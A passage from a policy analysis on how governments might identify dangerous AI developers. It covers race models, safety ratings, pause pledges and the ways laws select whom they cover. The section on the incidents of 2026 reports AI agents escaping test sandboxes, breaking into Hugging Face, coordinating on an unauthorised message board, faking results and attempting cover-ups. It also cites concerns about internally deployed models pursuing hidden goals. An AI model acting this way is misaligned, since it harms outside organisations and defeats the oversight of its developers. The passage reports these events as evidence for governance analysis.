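Another reader, on the AI Futures Project's blog, quotes a second estimate, that the covert project in the scenario has a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. This estimate doesn't give the chance of escaping detection alone. A combined chance of 7.5%, for example, could come from a 50% chance of staying hidden and a 15% chance of then being fast enough, or from 10% and 75%. The reader objected that China might run a secret project anyway, because an agreement that slowed the United States would benefit China even if the project never won.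 The group's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain about them.

Detecting a secret project helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much time a government would have. In its example, two countries agree to pause, and the one that is six months behind secretly breaks the agreement. It would need 12 months to catch up if it did so at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it did so two years in, because both countries would have kept adding chips while the frontier stood still. If the leader took three months to find the project and another three to respond, it would act in time in the first case and slightly too late in the second. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the paper does not estimate the chance of detection. Inspections would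 probably improve that chance, as they did for nuclear programmes, but the model suggests that they would have to work faster as a pause went on.

### Known developers with undisclosed systems

A well-known company can also have a dangerous system that outsiders have not heard of. Companies use new models themselves before releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Staff might use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor.

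OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. Between those dates it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, so anyone who judged the company by ChatGPT was underestimating it. When simeon_c ranked the likely builders of AGI in December 2022, GPT-4 had existed for four months but was still unannounced.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes two main dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A company might let a model automate AI research without noticing that the model was pursuing its own goals, and the model could then influence its successors. Or the company might use automated research to pull so far ahead that it gained enormous economic or political power before the public or the government understood what was happening. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would come too late in both cases. Apollo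 Research therefore recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, control who may use a model and for what, and share key information with governments.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that three to nine months typically passed between a company first having a new capability and announcing it. He expects the delay to be longer for AGI, because the company's leaders will fear a public backlash, government intervention and faster competition. Only a few dozen people might then judge whether the system was safe, and they would be in a hurry and have reasons to believe that it was. Even if they were right, the company's leaders and a few officials would control a system powerful enough to help them take over the government.

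Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race between developers worse. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's government would probably discover an American project anyway. He wants the public to know what the best internal systems can do, and he wants outside scientists to be able to study those systems and criticise a company's case that they are safe. He does not want companies to publish their models' parameters, which terrorists could use.

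A company might not be able to keep such a secret for long, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* reviews several reasons why. Training might depend on contact with millions of customers, which would force the company to release up-to-date models. Employees might also leak the secret, and a leak becomes more likely as the development gets more important and more people learn of it. But if 40 people know, and each has the 1% yearly chance of talking assumed above, the chance of a leak within six months is only 18%.

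Satellites and power meters are little help in identifying a company with a dangerous internal model, because it may have the same buildings, chips and electricity use as one that is serving customers or training an ordinary successor. Outsiders can estimate the company's computing capacity, which limits what it could have trained, but they cannot measure the model's abilities without access to the model. Their best evidence comes from the company's reports and its staff, and the company has some control over both.

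Kokotajlo's proposals would make the reports harder to avoid. One would require a company whose models reached certain test scores to keep publishing the best results of its internal systems. Another would require it to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. He accepts that this would tell some dangerous people about new capabilities sooner, but he thinks companies and governments tend to exaggerate the harm, because their main foreign rivals will often know already. He points out that the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

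## Whether a developer's conduct can be predicted: models, ratings and incidents

Satellite images, power records and chip sales can help an agency find a developer and estimate what it could build. They help much less in predicting how it will behave once it can build something dangerous. A few groups set out to kill, as Aum Shinrikyo did. AI companies mostly want to make useful products, so an agency has to predict which of them will misjudge a danger, or knowingly accept one to stay ahead of a rival. Researchers have built a mathematical model of each kind of failure. Since 2024 researchers have also published safety ratings of the leading companies, and in 2026 several of those companies reported incidents that can be compared with the ratings.

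### One optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for everyone, and they differ only in their estimates of how the step would turn out. If the step would do harm, most members will probably see this and hold back, but a single member who doesn't can still cause the harm. That member will tend to be whoever most underestimates the harm, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

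If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 5%, this comes to 23% for five developers and 64% for 20. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the step has a true value of −1, and each agent estimates that value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

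The formula does not show which developer will go wrong. If errors are pure chance, each of the 20 developers is equally likely to be the culprit, and an agency that watched two of them would catch only 10% of the wrong steps on average. Now suppose carelessness is a lasting trait, and two of the developers have a 32% chance each of going wrong while the other 18 have a 2% chance each. The average is still 5%, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is 68%, about the same as before. But an agency that watched the two careless developers would catch 64% of the wrong steps on average. An agency can name a likely culprit beforehand only if some developers are consistently more prone to errors of judgement than others.

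A developer's early caution sometimes fails to predict later conduct. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Anyone assessing Rotblat in early 1939 would have rated his caution highly and wrongly predicted that he would keep the idea to himself.

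The culprit may also be missing from the list of people able to act. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept the mechanism secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harmful.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, such as holding a vote among those able to act. A rational agent can also correct for the curse on its own by requiring a higher estimate before acting. In one version of their model, an agent acting alone should go ahead if its estimate of the step's value is above 0, but one of two agents should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54, and one of four only if it is above 1. Each agent needs to know roughly how many others there are. A company that thinks it has three rivals when it has 19 will act too readily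 even if it follows the rule, so a complete list of developers would be useful to developers themselves.

The argument faces two good objections. Bostrom and colleagues raise the first themselves, which is that mavericks who acted alone often seem to have done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession. The second objection is that AI developers' errors are probably not independent, because developers read the same research and hire one another's staff. If their errors always coincided, the chance that at least one developer went wrong would stay at 5% however many there were, and there would be no point in asking which one was the optimist.

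### How rivalry changes a careful developer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who understand the risk perfectly but each want to win. This is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, in which nobody gains by acting first.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

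Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then settles on

s = μ/(en),

or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears with two teams and drops to 60% with five.

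When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead. If the leader is 0.1 ahead and takes full precautions, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.9. With an enmity of 1, it would rather win unsafely than lose. The leader then has to cut its safety too, and both keep cutting until the second team has nothing to gain by going lower. In general, this happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. With the same values, the leader would therefore choose a safety level of 0.5 if its lead were 0.5, but it chooses 0.1 when its lead is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

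An agency that believed this model would give little weight to a company's character. It would worry about whichever company was ahead, especially when another was close behind, as is usual among the leading AI companies. It would also have to be careful about publishing its findings, because with two teams and μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn one another's capabilities.

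These percentages are not estimates of real risks, because the model assumes that the first AI settles everything, that precautions always reduce speed, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It therefore leaves out latecomers, who may be the more dangerous developers if each has only a small chance of causing a disaster. It also treats the race as a single contest, whereas real companies compete again with every new AI model and can punish one another for cheating. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models such a repeated contest and argues that developers could keep cooperating if sharing knowledge were rewarding enough, checks were affordable and punishments were credible. Its proofs are only sketches, so the paper is more useful as a list of things that might restrain developers than as evidence that those things will.

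### What the ratings measure

If carelessness is partly a lasting trait, a rating might detect it. The best-known rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), staff collected evidence on eight companies up to 8 November 2025 from published documents, test results and a voluntary survey of the companies. Eight outside experts graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The index's 35 indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test a model before release and protects whistleblowers. The overall score is an average, on a scale where an F is worth 0 and an A is worth 4.

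The table compares these grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
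| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Among the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, the top three kept their places, but the order of the other five changed. Rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between the two dates it is 0.79 for all eight companies, mostly because the top three stayed in place, and 0.1 for the other five. The December scores of those five were within 0.2 of one another, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

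Some of the changes may also reflect what companies told the institute rather than how they behaved. xAI answered the survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta answered only in 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* shows that Meta had the lowest score in the first edition, in 2024. Survey responses don't explain all the changes, since Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and Z.ai's score fell although it answered in both years.

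SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will handle catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

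Stelling and colleagues doubt that anyone could forecast a company's decisions from these documents. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Several companies also judge risk by comparison with their competitors. As in the race model, such a company could become less careful because a rival had.

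Both organisations rely on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also cannot assess how well a company protects its models' parameters, because companies rarely publish this information. This gap seriously limits predictions of incidents in which a company loses control of its own systems.

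### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident reported by the autumn of 2026 began inside OpenAI. In July the company was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI, the agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, as a by-product of trying to solve the test.

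The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the agents copied four private collections of code (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. There had been earlier signs inside the company. According to OpenAI's report, agents communicated with each other unexpectedly in May and caused an outage in early July.

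METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could be dangerous, examined the agents' conduct during the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, coordinating on a message board that nobody had authorised. No human at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone, so a forecaster who looked only at its staff's intentions would have missed the danger.

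Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Meta also reported rogue agents. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes Anthropic's and Meta's incidents as smaller than OpenAI's.

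Google's agents were part of a wider study that METR had published in May. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These included escapes from test environments, faked results and attempted cover-ups. Most were much less serious than a break-in at another company, but they show that OpenAI was not the only developer whose agents disobeyed.

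Britain's AISI saw related behaviour in simulations when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Did the grades predict the incidents?

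On a simple count, the grades predicted incidents worse than random guessing would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that their agents had gone rogue, and they had ranked second, first and sixth of eight in December 2025. Their average rank was 3, while three companies picked at random would average 4.5. This could easily be luck, because seven of the 56 ways to pick three companies out of eight give an average rank of 3 or better, a chance of one in eight.

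Better-graded companies would also be likely to report more incidents even if they were more careful, partly because their models are more capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the three highest grades in December, and only they have held the lead in capability since 2023. A weak model cannot break into another company, however badly its developer guards the model. AISI's results suggest that the model matters a lot, since Astra attacked unassigned targets more than four times as often as Sol. The same company made both, so its grade cannot explain the difference.

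Ideally one would compare companies with equally capable models and very different grades. The three leaders' grades in December (C+, C+ and C) were too similar for this.

A second reason is that some companies test more than others. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests of hacking ability, and the Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for running such tests. In December it gave both companies a B for risk assessment, while xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each got a D. A company that never runs these tests will have no escapes from them, but it may later have a disaster with a model whose abilities it never measured.

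Willingness to disclose matters as well. The table shows, with invented numbers, how testing and disclosure together could make a careless company look safe.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tests in a year | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of an escape in each test | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one escape in the year | 64% | 41% |
| Chance that the company would disclose it | 90% | 20% |
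| Chance that the public hears of an escape | 57% | 8% |

The careless company is five times as dangerous per test, but the public is seven times as likely to hear of an escape from the careful one. An agency that counted news reports would therefore watch the careful company instead of the careless one.

Disclosure in the United States was still voluntary when OpenAI announced its incident, as Congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained in an article carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI let outsiders in, but it set the terms of METR's investigation, limiting it to the week of the attack and allowing the three researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR's earlier set of 44 incidents is similarly limited because it could not include companies that did not take part.

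Late disclosure can affect the ratings too. The July 2026 index had a new indicator for major safety incidents, and its panel used evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic's earliest break-in had happened by then, but the panel could not consider it because Anthropic did not disclose it until the end of July.

The panel's written advice was somewhat more informative than its grades. The panel told OpenAI to assess the risks of using new models internally before using them widely. That was a reasonable warning, as an unreleased OpenAI model soon broke into Hugging Face, but it concerned everyday internal use. The break-in happened during a test, which is when a company is supposed to assess the risks.

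There are too few incidents, and the companies differ in too many other ways, to conclude that the grades are useless or that high grades are a bad sign. To check the grades fairly, someone would need to run the same tests on every company's models and report the number of escapes per test. METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The resulting count would depend less on which companies chose to disclose incidents, but an agency would still need to know how many tests each company had run. Even then, the agency would be measuring accidents that people noticed and stopped, and the company with the most of these may not be the one that causes a catastrophe.

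### Pledges to pause, and pauses

A company's promises should be easier to use as a forecast than a grade, since they state what the company will do. METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a promise to halt development of a model if it acquires dangerous capabilities before the company has suitable protections in place. This promise would be especially valuable if companies kept it.

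Anthropic had made this promise, but it replaced its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the race model predicts, because a leader in that model can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. To predict whether Anthropic will pause, an outsider now has to know both the size of its lead and what Anthropic believes that size to be.

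Anthropic went back on its word despite having the best score in every rating described above. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December to B− in July despite the change. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, but urged it to restore the pledge. A company can therefore improve its grade while weakening the promise most useful for predicting what it would do in an emergency.

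Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarises the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that some commitments were getting weaker. They point out that companies often revise their frameworks without explaining why, so outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

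Some companies now say they might pause development jointly, instead of promising to stop on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such statement depends on several companies, in several countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. Any one company could therefore prevent the pause by refusing, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If all nine companies in the July 2026 index had to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance of a pause would be 39%. For a 90% chance overall, each company would have to be about 99% likely to agree.

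OpenAI soon paused by itself, contrary to what this evidence might have suggested. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused for two weeks the part of training meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past its restrictions, OpenAI paused more broadly. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, quotes it as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

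The written policies were thus a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic's old pledge suggested that it would pause whatever its competitors did, but the company later changed the pledge. OpenAI's weakened pledge suggested that it would be reluctant to pause, but the company then paused twice in two months without waiting for its rivals. These pauses do not fully test either policy, because a two-week pause harms a company much less than an indefinite one that lets a competitor take the lead.

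Whether something had just gone wrong would have been a better predictor of OpenAI's two pauses. Both followed incidents that had embarrassed the company and exposed specific faults it could try to fix. An agency could reasonably expect other companies to react similarly to a public accident, although two pauses at one company are little evidence. It could not use that pattern to predict who would stop before a first accident, and if a system is dangerous enough, there may be no chance to stop afterwards.

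## How governance measures choose whom they cover

Nobody can yet reliably predict which developer will behave dangerously, so most governance measures apply the same requirements to every developer in a group. Some measures name the companies they cover. Others cover any developer that meets a criterion, such as using a certain amount of training compute. A few, such as limits on chip sales, can work even if nobody knows who the developer is.

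### Agreements between named companies

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test new models before release and to guard unreleased parameters against theft. Eight more made similar promises in September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

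At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The text is one page long, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Under the accord, each company should set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

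A voluntary agreement covers a company only if the company is invited and accepts. Microsoft and Amazon joined the agreements of 2023 and 2024 but did not sign the 2026 accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting that year. Companies can also influence the terms. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly pitched the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president and then drafted it himself.

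The table compares the signatories with the eleven leading developers of late 2026. Recall is the share of those eleven that signed, and precision is the share of signatories that are among the eleven.

| Agreement | Signatories | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, both rounds of 2023 | 15 | 4/11 (36%) | 4/15 (27%) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 | 7/11 (64%) | 7/16 (44%) |
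| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | 5/11 (45%) | 5/6 (83%) |

All three agreements included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the only companies to have held the lead since 2023. They covered the rest less well, even though all eleven companies existed by September 2023. The Seoul list has the best recall because its organisers invited companies from several continents. It missed four developers, all Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi), and the same four were missing from Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of developers above 10²⁵ FLOP. The accord has much better precision, but its organisers had an easier task because by 2026 they could see who was leading.

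The main advantage of these agreements is speed. The first White House commitments came four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. Agreements also place almost no burden on outsiders, because they bind only companies that consent.

For the same reason, a company can leave or reinterpret them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them in the past two years, and that no outside rule prevented this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

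Supporters can reply that voluntary promises often become law later, and the accord's text leaves that possibility open. Something similar has happened in California, where the largest developers must now by law publish a safety framework, as companies promised in Seoul, and follow it. This only partly answers ARI's objection that no law or current proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. A company could comply by following a weak framework.

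### The Entity List

Governments can also name companies without their agreement. The US Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send goods covered by American export rules without a licence. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury decides whether an organisation is acting against national security or foreign policy interests. By default, officials will refuse licence applications for the seven companies the committee added in November 2026.

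The committee needs a name and enough evidence to act, and gathering that evidence can take years. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was one of the seven. American officials suspected it of passing restricted chips to China, which the company denies. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, the inquiry began in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025. The government listed the company 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. Part of the delay may have been political. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and that the case then went to the Justice Department.

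The government may also list the wrong company. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and said it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights. Yeni Safak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba. Both accounts could be true, since a company can rent computing capacity without smuggling chips.

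Early identification is not always enough to stop a developer either. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but 15 months later the company, by then called Z.ai, came close to the frontier with GLM-5.1. Z.ai might have got there sooner, or gone further, with unrestricted access to American chips, but nobody can test that.

### Laws that set a test

A law that uses a test to decide whom it covers can apply to companies that lawmakers have never heard of. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that could pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model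 is not dangerous despite the compute, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, selects developers by training compute and revenue. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model). These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models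 internally.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same two tests, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315. In August 2026, ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. Utah's HB 286, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would have placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, died in the state senate after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

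No federal law had replaced the state laws by December 2026. The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors has proposed a revision that would let stricter state laws stand.

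The threshold of 10²⁶ operations keeps small companies out, because a training run that large costs about $140 million at $2 an hour per chip. The revenue test is harder to defend as a measure of danger. OpenAI earned far less than $500 million in the calendar year before it released GPT-4, as did Anthropic in the year before Claude 3 Opus took the lead. If California's revenue test had applied then, each would have escaped the heavier duties while it had the strongest model in the world. Revenue measures how well a company can afford to comply, but a company can build a frontier model with investors' money before it has much to sell.

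Companies object that each state may write its own test. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued in December that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses the most and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But that figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, of which the frontier laws are a small part. The frontier laws also exempt most small businesses. California and New York use the same two tests, so a developer does not yet have to apply different tests to find out whether each state's law covers it.

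### A test that nobody can read

The federal government also reviews frontier models under a confidential, voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September a coalition asked the president to release the framework, in a letter published by ARI (2026). ARI's August paper claims that the administration regularly prevents companies from releasing frontier models, using unspecified criteria.

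The one advantage of a secret test is that a developer cannot train a model to stay just below it. But a new company cannot tell whether the review applies to it, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat rivals alike. In practice, a secret test works much like identification by name, because officials have to notice a developer before they can review its model.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

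In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws should choose which companies to cover based on characteristics of the company rather than its models. They illustrate this with a test of $1 billion in past or planned yearly spending on AI research and development. A law could instead count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from a weakness in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in compute costs, because critics pointed out that falling prices would bring in ever more models. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly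 fell below the threshold. Models like it can also do better when they have longer to work on a question, so part of their ability comes from compute used after training, which the threshold ignores.

Automated research would make training compute even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the law covers the second model because the first helped to invent it, and how the law applies if people did half the work or if the second model designs a third.

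A law could instead cover companies whose models show dangerous abilities in tests, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give companies a reason not to look for them. A company that never tested its model for hacking ability would stay outside the law. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the public already hears more about companies that test than about those that don't, and such a law would widen that gap.

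The proposal draws on Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that an AI developer is more like a bank than a medicine. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI developer might have one model that can plan and act on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker one that has it. Each might pose little danger alone, but together they could be dangerous. Regulators would miss this if they assessed each model separately, or if they ignored staff vetting or the protection of research secrets.

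Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a duty to report on every new model would lead to arguments about which changes count. A company can instead be required to report on all its systems at regular intervals. Its duties could range from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options.

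A company might evade the test by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier. That is convincing for a well-known company, but less so for one like DeepSeek, whose money came from a hedge fund.

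The objection that the test covers too few developers is harder to answer. At the prices used above, a company that spent $900 million a year, all of it on compute, could pay for six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP without meeting the test. The final training run for a model that matched Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would cost only about $8 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier, but reply that a special regime for the largest companies would still be necessary because the newest and least understood risks would appear there first. They admit that they have no very good answer for the developers behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between governments.

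The two kinds of test therefore miss different companies. A compute test misses a company that gets good results from small training runs, a revenue test misses one that has not started selling, and a spending test misses one that keeps its spending low. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention laws that would apply to a developer that meets any one of several tests. Such a law would miss fewer companies than any single test, but it would also cover more companies that pose no danger.

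### Chip controls

A government that restricts chips needs to know where the chips are going, but not who is developing AI. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, whether the buyer plans to train a frontier model or run a film recommendation system.

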